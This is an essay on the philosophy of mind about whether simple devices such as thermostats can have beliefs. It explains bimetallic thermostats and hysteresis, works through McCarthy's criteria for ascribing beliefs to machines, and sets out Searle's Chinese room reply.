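# Whether thermostats have beliefs, and whether our standard of belief is too human

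## How a thermostat works and what counts as a belief

Philosophers of mind and artificial intelligence researchers have argued about whether thermostats have beliefs. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. The philosopher John Searle replied that any theory with that result is false. Thermostats make a good test case because nobody disagrees about how they work, so people who disagree about whether a thermostat has beliefs must disagree about what belief is.

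The question of whether thermostats have beliefs has led to a second question, about our standard of belief. Our idea of belief comes from humans, and it may fit them so closely that it would miss another kind of mind. People now ask both questions about language models, the programs behind chatbots, where the answers matter more.

### The device

The working part of an old-fashioned wall thermostat is a bimetallic strip, two thin ribbons of different metals bonded face to face. Metals expand as they warm, some more than others. The change in length is ΔL = αL₀ΔT, where L₀ is the original length, ΔT is the change in temperature, and α is a coefficient that depends on the metal. UCSB Physics' *Bimetallic strip* gives α as 18 to 19 millionths per degree Celsius for brass and 10.8 to 12.5 millionths for steel. If a 10 cm strip warms by 2 °C, the brass on its own would lengthen by about 3.6 thousandths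 of a millimetre and the steel by about 2.4. The bond keeps the layers from sliding past each other, so the strip bends, with the brass on the outside of the curve. The strip is useful because its free end moves much farther than either metal lengthens.

In a thermostat the strip is usually a spiral, with one end attached to the mechanism that adjusts the temperature setting. As the room cools, the other end moves toward an electrical contact. When it touches the contact, it completes a circuit and the furnace comes on. As the furnace warms the room, the strip warms too, bends away from the contact and breaks the circuit. Heating engineers say that a thermostat "calls for heat" when it turns the furnace on, but using this phrase doesn't commit them to any view about minds.

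A thermostat that started and stopped the heat at exactly 20 °C would switch too often. *Hysteresis*, a simulation-language tutorial in Modelica by Example, models a thermostat with a single switching point. After about 0.2 seconds of simulated time, the heater switches on and off so fast that the graph of its output looks like a solid rectangle. Real thermostats avoid this by leaving a gap between the temperature that starts the heat and the temperature that stops it. Some use a bimetallic disc that pops inside out at an upper temperature, opening the switch, and pops back only at a somewhat lower one. Others use a small magnet that holds the contact closed until a bimetallic strip bends hard enough to pull free.

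Suppose the owner of a thermostat with such a gap sets it to 20 °C. It turns the heat on below 19 °C, turns it off above 21 °C, and changes nothing in between. We will call this the standard thermostat.

### One cycle, and one bit of memory

Put the standard thermostat in a room on a day when the air outside is at 5 °C. The documentation for Vensim, another simulation program, has a simple rule for how fast such a room cools: divide the difference between inside and outside by a "cooling time", which in its example is eight hours. At 20 °C the room therefore loses 15/8 of a degree an hour, or just under two. Suppose also that the furnace would add 6 °C an hour to a room that lost no heat at all. Then the temperature T changes at a rate of

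dT/dt = 6s − (T − 5)/8 degrees per hour,

where s is 1 when the furnace is on and 0 when it is off. Start the clock at the moment the furnace goes off, and one full cycle runs like this:

| Minutes elapsed | Room temperature | Furnace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 °C | goes off |
| 31 | 20 °C, falling | off |
| 64 | 19 °C | comes on |
| 78 | 20 °C, rising | on |
| 93 | 21 °C | goes off |

The room passes through 20 °C at minute 31, when the furnace is off, and again at minute 78, when it is on, though nobody has touched the dial. So the temperature and the setting together do not determine whether the furnace is on. Something in the control system must retain some information about what happened earlier.

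The switching rule sets s to 1 if T is below 19 and to 0 if T is above 21. Otherwise, s keeps its old value. The thermostat therefore has a memory, which is one bit because s has only two possible values. A simulation of the thermostat must include this memory too. Modelica by Example calls such a system "stateful" and warns that an ordinary "if" statement cannot reproduce it, because an "if" depends only on present values. The Vensim documentation treats it as an apparent paradox that the furnace's switching depends on whether the furnace is already on, and resolves it by adding a variable for the furnace's last known state.

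Where the bit sits depends on how the manufacturer built the thing. In the version with the disc, it is the disc's shape, bulging one way or the other. In the version with the magnet, it is whether the contact is being held shut. (Engineers call this kind of dependence on the past hysteresis.)

The bit holds a little information about the room's past, not a record of its temperature. If the switch is on, the room was below 19 °C more recently than it was above 21 °C, provided that the device works and the room has crossed at least one of those limits since the device was installed. Anyone who wants to credit the standard thermostat with a belief has little to work with beyond this bit, the bend of the metal and the position of the dial.

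### Belief, desire and aboutness

In everyday English, "I believe so" often signals doubt, but philosophers use "believe" more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is, roughly, to take it to be the case, and most of what we believe in this sense is ordinary, such as that we have heads or that there is a mug on the desk. A person can believe the mug is there without thinking about it.

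A belief has propositional content, which is what the believer takes to be the case. We state this content after the word "that" when we report the belief, and the belief is true or false depending on whether its content is true. Sentences in different languages can express the same proposition, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do. Different mental states can also share a proposition. If one person hopes that the room is warm, another doubts it, and a third is sure of it, all three have an attitude to the same proposition, which is why philosophers call such states propositional attitudes.

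On the usual account, belief and desire differ in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so if Anna believes the room is warm when it is cold, she is mistaken and should change her belief. If she merely wants the room to be warm, she has made no mistake, and satisfying her desire means changing the room.

A thermostat is easy to describe in terms of belief and desire. The closed switch is a belief that the room is too cold, the dial setting is a desire for 20 °C, and when the two conflict, the room changes to fit the desire. The dispute is over whether this description is more than a manner of speaking. One problem is that the closed switch could just as well be the command "heat the room" as the report "the room is too cold". Because the switch sends only a single bit straight to the furnace, it is hard to see what would make it one rather than the other.

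Beliefs and desires are also about things, and the technical word for this is intentionality. The word is misleading, because intentionality has nothing to do with acting on purpose. A thought about a chair has it even if the thinker has no plans for the chair. Philosophers distinguish original intentionality, which a state has in its own right, from derived intentionality, which a thing has only because people use or interpret it in a certain way. The figure 20 on the thermostat's dial has the derived kind. It stands for a temperature there, but on a hotel door it would stand for a room. Anna's thought that the room is cold, by contrast, seems to be about the room whether or not anybody interprets her.

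It is harder to say whether the bend of the metal strip is about the temperature without anyone interpreting it. The bend varies with the temperature whether or not anyone is looking, which suggests that it is. But the length of a steel rail also varies with the temperature, and few people would say that this makes it about the temperature.

### Four accounts of belief

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief, and the main accounts differ on what evidence would show that something has one.

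On the representational account, a believer has a stored inner representation with the content of the belief. A representation is an inner state that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. The system must be able to use the state to draw conclusions and make plans, not just store it. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view, thought that these representations were sentences in an inner language, while others have compared them to maps. To test a thermostat, an investigator would look inside for a part that stands for the room's temperature, then check whether the rest of the mechanism uses it that way. A follower of Fodor would also look for parts that recombine as the parts of thoughts do. Anyone who can think that the hall is colder than the bedroom, for example, can normally also think that the bedroom is colder than the hall.

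Dispositionalists think a thermostat's internal mechanism matters only incidentally to whether it has beliefs. On their account, to believe that it is raining is to be disposed to act and react as though it is, for example by relying on it in one's plans, agreeing when someone says so, and being surprised to find that it isn't. An old objection is that a belief alone never disposes anyone to act, since a person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. Many later dispositionalists accept this and include desires and private feelings in their profile of a believer. For the thermostat, they would list what it would do in all sorts of conditions, including ones that never arise, and see how much of that profile it matches.

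According to functionalism, a belief is any state that perception and reasoning typically produce and that combines with desires to produce intentions. The material doesn't matter, just as a hard drive can be made of plastic or steel. A functionalist would therefore ask whether the thermostat's internal state interacts with other inner states or only connects the input, cold air, to the output, a signal to the furnace.

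Interpretationists, chiefly Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, say that a thing has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Davidson was thinking of how we interpret a stranger whose language we don't know. Dennett asks whether describing a thing in terms of beliefs and desires lets us see a pattern in its behaviour that we would miss, or find only with great effort, if we described its mechanism. To apply his test to the thermostat, we would describe it once in terms of metal and contacts and once in terms of belief and desire, then compare what each description lets us predict and how much work the predictions take. Both philosophers accept that if two interpretations do equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct.

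These four views overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist, and that Dennett's view is compatible with functionalism. So it would be a mistake to decide whether a thermostat has beliefs by counting how many of the views imply that it does.

### Belief, representation and experience

The questions of whether a machine has beliefs, inner representations, or experiences can have different answers, but people often argue about the first as though it were the same as one of the others.

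Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north also points downward, so the bacteria swim toward deep water and away from the oxygen near the surface, which is toxic to them. On the theory of the philosopher Fred Dretske, an inner system represents when it has the function of tracking some feature of the world, and the magnets seem to qualify. Yet Dretske denied that the bacteria have full beliefs, because they lack a connected set of such systems and cannot learn by association. So it is possible, at least on one serious theory, to have representations and no beliefs. (Dretske also thought that the exact point at which a creature becomes rich enough to count as a believer was mostly a question of terminology, which ought to make anyone a little wary of a fierce argument about where the line falls.)

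A man in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, so a belief can exist while its owner is experiencing nothing. This does not show that something that never has experiences could have beliefs, and some philosophers think it could not. Declan Smithies holds that to believe something is to feel conviction about it or to be disposed to feel it, so on his view a thing that cannot feel anything believes nothing. Anyone who says that a thermostat obviously has no beliefs because it feels nothing is assuming that belief requires the capacity to feel, which is controversial and needs defending.

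### Anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism

The human case can mislead us in two ways. The first is anthropomorphism, which is crediting a non-human thing with human traits it lacks. Someone who says that a thermostat is sulking, and means it literally, is anthropomorphizing it.

Anthropocentrism means treating the human form of a capacity as the standard that every other form must meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist. He behaves just as a human being would, and nobody knows what is inside his head. If doctors examined him and found nothing resembling a human brain, it would be anthropocentric to conclude from that alone that he had never believed that tax returns are due in April, because this would treat the human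 way of having beliefs as the only way.

To most people who hear Rudolfo's story, the doctors seem biased. A philosopher who thinks belief requires a certain inner structure would say that the case reveals something about Rudolfo and is no evidence of bias. The charge of anthropomorphism has the same weakness, because attributing beliefs to a thermostat is anthropomorphic only if it lacks them, and McCarthy and Searle disagreed about whether it does. Both accusations need support from an independent idea of what belief requires.

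## McCarthy's case that thermostats have beliefs, 1976–1983

### Purpose as feedback

The argument about machine beliefs had a forerunner in the 1940s, when scientists and philosophers argued about whether machines have purposes. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) held in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that some do. Their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

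The three proposed to study a thing by its inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal workings. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing stands in some definite relation to another object or event. They denied that this definition covers every machine. Roulette wheels are designed to behave purposelessly. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move toward any final condition. A gun can be used to hit a target, but it can also be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo does count as purposeful, because pursuing the goal is part of how it works.

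The torpedo steers by its own error. Engineers call this negative feedback: the gap between a thing's present state and the goal controls what the thing does next, in a way that tends to close the gap. Rosenblueth and colleagues didn't discuss thermostats, but the standard thermostat fits their account well. Its goal is a room near 20 °C, and an error of a degree either way switches the heat. (The thought wasn't entirely new. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a very similar thesis in 1917, with the thermostat among his examples.)

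The three authors had defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Another philosopher, Richard Taylor, pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that by this definition a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also doubted that anyone can identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to almost everything in their paper.

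A better definition easily answers the complaint about still objects, but the complaint about human purposes is harder to answer and also applies to belief. If the thermostat's goal is only its owner's goal attributed to the device, then its belief that the room is too cold may also be only its owner's.

### When it is legitimate to say that a machine believes something

McCarthy moved from purposes to beliefs in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). The computer file of his draft is labelled F76, which suggests that he began it in 1976. He was trying to build intelligent programs, and he thought they would have to reason about what others know. A program that plans trips, for example, has to work out what a travel agent knows and what an airline's computer knows. So he wanted rules for ascribing mental qualities to physical systems, that is, for saying that a given system has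 a given mental state. This reversed the question philosophers had often asked, which was how to reduce mental qualities to physical ones.

McCarthy held that ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behavior, or repair or improve it. He added that ascribing beliefs is perhaps never logically required, even for human beings. It is most straightforward for machines whose workings we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose workings we mostly don't know.

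McCarthy's condition for legitimacy is stricter than it looks. If Anna believes that the room is too cold, we can expect her to put on a sweater, to say so if asked, and to be surprised when a thermometer reads 25 °C. We can expect the standard thermostat with that belief only to turn on the heat. The two statements of belief therefore share at best a small part of their information.

McCarthy got around this by considering mental qualities one at a time. Machines of his day had "rather varied little minds", he wrote, so it made no sense to demand every human mental quality before granting any. He said he wouldn't try to meet objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". That is reasonable if X is a sense of humour, but less so if X is something belief requires, such as the ability to draw a conclusion. His policy gives no way of telling which kind of X an objector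 means.

### Six reasons to talk about beliefs anyway

Suppose we have the complete listing of a computer program. The listing, together with the environment, determines everything the program will do, and in principle we could find out what it will do by simulating both. McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it all the same:

1. We usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and what we do manage to learn about it may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
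2. A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or we may not know enough about the environment to start one.
3. Talk of beliefs may let us derive general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could establish.
4. The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the code.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. A programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief, then look into the code just far enough to see how the program stores that belief and what caused it.
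6. The difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

McCarthy's best example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. A user complains that the system won't run his job. Possible explanations are that the system believes that he doesn't want to run, that he has just run, or that he has used up his quota. Someone who knows little about how the system works internally can often test these explanations.

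As McCarthy said, all six reasons concern the limits of what we can know or calculate. He used the game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to argue against the view that we could therefore stop ascribing beliefs if we knew enough. Life is a grid of cells, each on or off. At each step, an off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on if two or three are. All other cells are off at the next step. These rules allow patterns that work as computers and copy themselves, and McCarthy imagined a number of these patterns as robots that live on the grid and compete or cooperate with one another.

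Each robot could know the complete physics of its world and the world's initial state and still be unable to predict the other robots by simulating them, because the simulation would run slower than the world. No other method could work for every pattern either, because a robot could use it to predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy concluded, though without a proof, that a successful robot would need to attribute beliefs and goals to the others, even if it knew all the physics of its world.

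These reasons give only weak support for ascribing beliefs to a thermostat. Anyone who takes off the cover can see its state. The 93-minute cycle traced earlier takes seconds to calculate, and a two-line switching rule yields all the general statements one could want. McCarthy's last two reasons have some force, because the designer may have thought about the device in terms such as "it thinks the room is too cold", and those terms may be a handy way to describe how one faulty thermostat differs from another. McCarthy conceded that the benefit of describing thermostats this way was modest.

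### Exact concepts in rough theories

People often distrust the concept of belief because a close look at a brain or a thermostat seems to reveal only cells or metal. McCarthy answered that a concept can be perfectly definite within a theory that is only approximately true of the world.

McCarthy illustrated this with two ski instructors arguing over why a student fell. One says that the student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. The other says he fell because he didn't put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the first instructor was right. According to McCarthy, they can agree because they share a theory of skiing in which the bend of the knees and the placement of weight can vary independently. Neither instructor has to imagine an entire alternative world in which the student's knees were bent.

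In the mathematical version, a quantity u depends on three others, u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. Suppose that x, y and z are all 1. Within the theory, "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true, because the theory lets us change x and hold y and z fixed. In the real world, changing x might also change y to 3, and then u might not be 5, so the claim may have no definite truth value outside the theory.

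More generally, let T be a detailed theory with states s, and T′ a simpler one with states s′. T′ applies only to some of the states s, and each of those corresponds to some s′. Some quantities in T′ match quantities in T, but others exist only in T′, and any definition of them in terms of s would look arbitrary. McCarthy thought that intention and deliberate action were of this second kind.

His paper doesn't apply this to the thermostat, but it easily could. Consider the sentence "if it had believed that the room was OK, it would not have called for heat". To evaluate it, we need a theory that treats belief and goal as separate parts, so that we can change one and keep the other. The metal isn't divided that way. In the spiral type of thermostat, a falling temperature and a hand turning up the dial both bring the strip closer to the same contact, so a closed contact doesn't by itself show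 whether the room has cooled or someone has asked for more warmth. The division into belief and goal is part of T′. McCarthy would say that this is also true of skiing, where people still find what the instructors say meaningful.

### Judging a whole set of beliefs at once

McCarthy preferred to define a machine's beliefs by its internal state rather than its behaviour. He thought behavioural definitions awkward because one mental state can stop another from showing, as when someone thinks a person thick-headed but is too polite to say so.

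For a machine whose structure we know, we can write a belief predicate B(s, p) by hand. It is true when the machine, in state s, believes the sentence p. For a thermostat this takes a few lines. McCarthy thought it impossible to write a single formula that would do the same for every machine in every world, so he proposed a second-order definition, β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a good belief predicate for machine M in world W. A good predicate ascribes the beliefs we think M would have, even if those beliefs are false.

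It is a little like judging a dictionary of an unfamiliar language. We may have no general recipe for translating every word of every language correctly, but we can still compare two complete dictionaries and say that one makes better sense of the language's speakers. McCarthy himself compared it to codebreaking. A codebreaker guesses at the cipher system and the text together, and stops when the message comes out as sensible prose. She doesn't prove that her solution is the only one, but a second solution almost never turns up unless the message is very short.

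The sentences p belong to a language that we choose for our own convenience. McCarthy didn't assume that the machine contains anything like them. This is how he could speak of the beliefs of dogs, corporations and thermostats without supposing that any of them think in English. It also explains his remark that a thermostat can believe "The room is too cold" without understanding the concept of "too cold". The internal structure of the sentence, he wrote, is part of our language and not of the thermostat's. (A follower of Fodor, who expects thoughts to have recombinable parts, would take this as an admission that the thermostat has no belief at all.)

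More than one predicate may be reasonably good. In that case, McCarthy proposed, the machine believes p in state s only if every reasonably good predicate is true of s and p.

### The thermostat against the criteria

McCarthy's example works like a standard thermostat. He wrote that the simplest belief predicate ascribes three possible beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, "The room should be OK". Under this predicate, the thermostat has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on.

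He had seven criteria for a good predicate, all of them matters of degree.

| What McCarthy wants from a set of beliefs | How the standard thermostat does |
|---|---|
| It contains obvious consequences of some of its members | The thermostat does no reasoning |
| It changes sensibly, by inference, observation or communication, and not too fast | The belief changes with the temperature of the strip |
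| It is as consistent as possible | The thermostat never believes two of the three sentences at once |
| With the goals, it makes the behaviour somewhat rational | The thermostat calls for heat when it believes the room is too cold and stops the heat when it believes the room is too hot |
| It contains what the machine asserts, unless the machine is lying | The thermostat asserts nothing and sends only commands |
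| It includes beliefs about the machine's own beliefs, where we need them | The thermostat has none |
| It is economical | Three possible beliefs, one at a time |

McCarthy thought the thermostat passed, though not in a very interesting way. He also pointed out that the same three beliefs and one goal fit thermostats that work differently, whether they use a bimetallic strip or an electronic sensor.

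The thermostat meets McCarthy's criterion less clearly than it first appears to. "The room is too cold" obviously implies "The room is not too hot", but McCarthy's list leaves out that consequence. He could restrict the language to his three sentences, leaving no consequences to miss, but then the thermostat satisfies the criterion only because we chose a language too limited for it to fail.

McCarthy also wanted a machine to be rational, in the sense of doing what it believes will achieve its goals. He ascribed to the thermostat the belief that the room is too cold and the goal that the room be OK. To have a reason to call for heat, it would also have to believe that heat will make the room warmer, and McCarthy ascribed no such belief. Dennett's later, longer list of thermostat beliefs includes one of this kind. Elsewhere in the paper, McCarthy distinguished believing a rule of logic from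 merely using it, and he could say that the thermostat merely uses the connection between furnaces and warmth. But then the thermostat would be doing what will in fact achieve its goal, rather than what it believes will achieve it.

The three-belief predicate also has trouble with the dial. Suppose the room is at 20 °C and someone turns the setting up from 20 to 25. Under this predicate, the thermostat still wants the room to be OK, but its belief changes from "OK" to "too cold", though the room hasn't changed. Common sense would say that what the thermostat wants has changed. McCarthy offered an alternative that captures this, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He said it wasn't clear which predicate was better, though we would need the alternative to talk about a faulty thermometer.

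The most serious difficulty comes from the thermostat's one bit of memory. Whenever the room is at 20 °C, the thermostat believes the room is OK and wants it to be OK, yet the furnace is off at minute 31 of the cycle and on at minute 78. The beliefs and the goal therefore don't determine what the furnace is doing. McCarthy can reply that the thermostat sends a message only when it believes the room is too cold or too hot, and that the furnace otherwise carries on as before. This reply works if the memory is in the furnace. But in the thermostats described earlier, the memory is in the thermostat's own switch, and McCarthy said he would like to count changes of internal state as changes of belief wherever this was reasonable.

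Someone could therefore propose a rival predicate that depends only on the switch. Under it, the thermostat believes "The room needs heat" when the switch is on and "The room doesn't need heat" when it is off. This predicate has two possible beliefs instead of three. They change twice in a cycle instead of four times, and they always match the furnace. By McCarthy's own standard of economy, it looks better than his predicate. But at minute 78 it ascribes "The room needs heat", while his ascribes "The room is OK". If both predicates are reasonably good, and the thermostat believes only what all the good ones agree on, then it believes nothing at minute 78.

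McCarthy expected that radically different and equally good ascriptions would be rare for systems of practical interest. That may be right for time-sharing systems and people. But he had also said that a coded message can have two solutions when it is very short, and a thermostat is so simple that it may likewise allow two equally good ascriptions.

### Cars, a stuck valve and cut wires

McCarthy denied that whether we can ascribe beliefs to a machine depends mainly on its complexity. He noted that cars are more complex than thermostats, but it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them, and the same may be true of a computer's hardware apart from its program. He gave no reason, though his criteria suggest one. The driver controls most of what a car does through the wheel and pedals, so ascribing beliefs and goals to the car would explain little of its behaviour.

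McCarthy took one example from his own house, where thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each floor and a third kept the central water supply at the right temperature. One day, when it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. As he described it, a controller had *tried* to turn off the water and *couldn't*, because a valve was stuck.

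Belief talk is of some use in the story, because sorting the possible faults into false beliefs and failed attempts helps the plumber decide which part of the house to check. An engineer could sort them just as well by asking whether the sensor or the valve was at fault. McCarthy also concluded that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded. The one in the story couldn't turn off the water, but there was no reason to say that it *knew* it couldn't, so it could neither report the failure nor work around it. The family had to work around it by shutting everything down until the house cooled and then letting both floors warm up together. Here the vocabulary of belief describes a real difference between two designs, which might matter to a buyer.

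McCarthy also considered whether a thermostat still knows if the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He wanted to say yes, because a repairer would find it helpful to think so. The strip still bends and the contact still closes, and the fault is in the wires. But nothing the thermostat does now serves its goal, so it fails the test of rationality. McCarthy's excuse, as he called it, was that we may describe it as a broken temperature control system and not just as a collection of parts. That seems right, but a collection of parts is a broken control system only in relation to what somebody made it for, and Taylor could fairly ask whether McCarthy's description relies on human purposes without saying so.

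### The electric blanket

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs the concept of belief to understand a thermostat. He said he had called it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to thermostats "partly as a provocation" to people who thought doing so was intellectual sloppiness. By 1983 he had answered Searle, the best-known of those he provoked, and he restated his case for general readers in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, an article for *Psychology Today*. A line from his *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983) sums up his position: "Do machines think? Yes, but not much at present."

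In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy found support in the instructions for an electric blanket. The manufacturer told owners to keep the control away from radiators, where it would "think" that the whole room was hot and make the bed too cold, and from cold window sills, where it would "think" that the room was cold and make the bed too hot. McCarthy said that the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. He allowed that most people don't need the word "think" to understand the control, but said it probably helped some of them.

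A word can help customers without being true. A manual could say that the blanket gets upset near radiators, and this might keep it off the radiator just as well. McCarthy distinguished good anthropomorphism from bad by arguing that we should ascribe human characteristics to a thing when this expresses something we can't say as conveniently in another way. By this standard, "This terminal hates me!" was still silly. *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), a set of notes for the same project, limits us to ascribing the mental qualities that a machine's structure and behaviour warrant. On this view, a thermostat may believe that the room is too cold, but it has no beliefs about itself, such as that it is a thermostat.

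But if convenience is the test, the thermostat itself is a doubtful case. "The contact is closed" is at least as convenient as "it believes that the room is too cold", and McCarthy had conceded this in 1979. He defended including the thermostat by comparing belief with number. In an early draft of the article, he wrote that if thermostats were all we had to think about, we wouldn't bother with the concept of belief, just as we wouldn't bother with numbers if every set we cared about had one member. Since we do have larger sets to count, the number system works best if it includes one and zero. The thermostat corresponds to one and a stone to zero. In his notes, he compared refusing the easy cases to starting the number system with two.

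McCarthy's best argument is his analogy between thermostats and the numbers 0 and 1. It depends on whether thermostats obey the same laws as more complex believers. Mathematicians accept 0 and 1 as numbers because the laws of arithmetic hold for them without special exceptions. Addition, for example, can be done in either order whether the numbers are 0 and 1 or 317 and 46. If the general truths about belief held for thermostats in some reduced form, it would be arbitrary to exclude them. Some do hold. A thermostat's belief comes from observation and can be false, as in the example of the blanket on the window sill. Others hold only trivially. For example, a thermostat draws no bad inferences because it draws no inferences at all. The analogy doesn't establish which of these laws are essential, so it can't settle whether a thermostat is a limiting case of a believer or not a believer at all.

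McCarthy's other defence used the example "The dog wants to go out". He wrote that this sentence is useful because it connects with the dog's behaviour and nervous system, and because it corresponds "in an informative way" with similar statements about people. It isn't shorthand for any particular thing the dog did or will do next, or for some fact about its nervous system, and it doesn't imply that the dog can form the thought "I want to go out". Requiring an informative correspondence is weaker, and more plausible, than his 1979 requirement that an ascription express the same information about a machine as about a person. But it leaves open how much correspondence is enough, and a dog corresponds to a person in far more ways than a thermostat does.

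The article also describes a machine whose users would have no convenient alternative to talking about what it believes. McCarthy imagined that in ten or twenty years Honeywell might sell a climate controller that knew each family member's preferences, detected who was in the room, and compromised between them using a formula described in a technical appendix. A person sitting in an uncomfortable room might then suspect that the controller had forgotten what he liked, had confused him with Grandpa, or considered Grandpa more important. A child who couldn't read the appendix could still ask someone to tell the controller that Grandpa wasn't there.

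### Whether the criteria exclude trivial cases

McCarthy used a rule of economy to avoid ascribing beliefs to a stone. The rule compares two belief predicates, B₁ and B₂, where B₂ ascribes every belief that B₁ does and some more. If B₁ accounts for all the state changes and outputs that B₂ accounts for, we should prefer B₁. A stone that doesn't change or do anything has no state changes or outputs to account for, so we should prefer the predicate that ascribes no beliefs to it.

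Real stones do change, though, warming in the sun and cooling at night. The steel rail, whose length varies with the temperature, is a clearer case. Suppose we say the rail believes "It is hot" when it is long and "It is cold" when it is short. These beliefs are consistent, change at a sensible pace, and follow the surroundings. The rail doesn't act on them, but McCarthy introduced goals to strengthen his criteria, not as a requirement for every believer. If we do require goals, neither the rail nor the stone has beliefs.

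McCarthy's account still counts a marble in a bowl as having beliefs. If the marble is pushed up any side, to any height below the rim, it rolls back down. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau uses this example against the tradition that began with Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. The marble seems to aim at the bottom as persistently as any torpedo aims at a ship, but nobody thinks that it really has a goal. For McCarthy's purposes, we could ascribe to it the goal of being at the bottom and, at any moment, either the belief that it is at the bottom or the belief that it is to one side. Its movements would then be the ones needed to correct its position.

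McCarthy's rule compares belief predicates only with one another, so economy alone doesn't rule out beliefs for the marble. The marble moves, and a predicate that ascribes no beliefs to it explains none of its movement. We could also require a belief predicate to explain behavior better than the best physical description does. The marble would then have no beliefs, since gravity and the shape of the bowl explain everything it does. But the thermostat would have none either, because McCarthy chose it precisely because we can understand it completely without beliefs. The rule therefore ascribes beliefs to the marble unless we add a requirement that also denies them to the thermostat.

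Demanding more complexity doesn't help either. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who wanted to save the feedback account of goals, required that independent variables govern a goal-directed system. Bedau answered with examples of more elaborate pendulums. One hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, so two independent variables affect it. Another has a steel bob with a magnet underneath, so two independent forces restore it to rest. As he says, adding a magnet to a pendulum doesn't give it a goal. McCarthy's remark about cars gave him reason to agree with Bedau.

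One of McCarthy's criteria came close to distinguishing a thermostat from a marble. It mentions observations, which he defined as beliefs about the environment based on information that comes in "on the input lines". A thermostat has one part that responds to the room and another that switches the furnace. A marble has no such parts, and the force that would have to carry information about its position is the same force that moves it. If McCarthy had required a separate channel for information, he could have attributed beliefs to the thermostat but not to the marble. However, he listed observation as only one of several ways in which a belief may reasonably change.

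The blanket manual points to another difference. The manual describes it as a mistake when a control on a window sill registers cold in a warm room. It is harder to say how a marble could be mistaken about where it is. The nearest case might be a marble lodged in a dent halfway down the bowl, but that is a mistake only to someone who wanted the marble at the bottom. Similarly, the blanket's control registers the temperature of the window sill correctly, and is wrong only because the manufacturer meant it to respond to the room.

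## Searle's reply that a thermostat is not a candidate, 1980–1996

McCarthy had meant to provoke people, and he soon provoked Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He had no objection to weak AI, which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind. He discussed the thermostat in about two paragraphs, in the middle of a reply to an objection from someone other than McCarthy.

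Searle's main argument is the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back, based only on the shapes of the symbols he receives. The people outside regard what they pass in as stories and questions, and what he passes out as answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

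Some researchers at Berkeley replied that the whole system, meaning the man together with his rules and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. He also objected that by this reasoning stomachs and livers would understand things too, since one can describe a stomach as taking in information, transforming it and producing more. He quoted McCarthy's sentence about thermostats as an example of AI researchers blurring the distinction between minds and everything else.

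Searle said he wouldn't argue against McCarthy's claim. He asserted that anyone who studies the mind begins by knowing that people have beliefs and that devices such as thermostats and telephones don't, so a theory that denies this must be false. But he also argued briefly that real beliefs have features a "hunk of metal on the wall" couldn't have, and that if it did have beliefs, mind would be everywhere and strong AI couldn't say what sets minds apart. Earlier in the article, he had explained that people talk as if thermostats had minds because they extend their own intentionality to their tools.

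### Whether the Chinese room applies to a thermostat

Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't show that thermostats lack beliefs, because it is about programs, and a bimetallic thermostat works without one. Searle thought that intentionality depends on the causal powers of a physical thing. He allowed that Martians might have it with brains made of different stuff, and called this an empirical question. To rule out thermostats, he therefore needs a further, very plausible premise that brass and steel lack the required powers when arranged as a thermostat.

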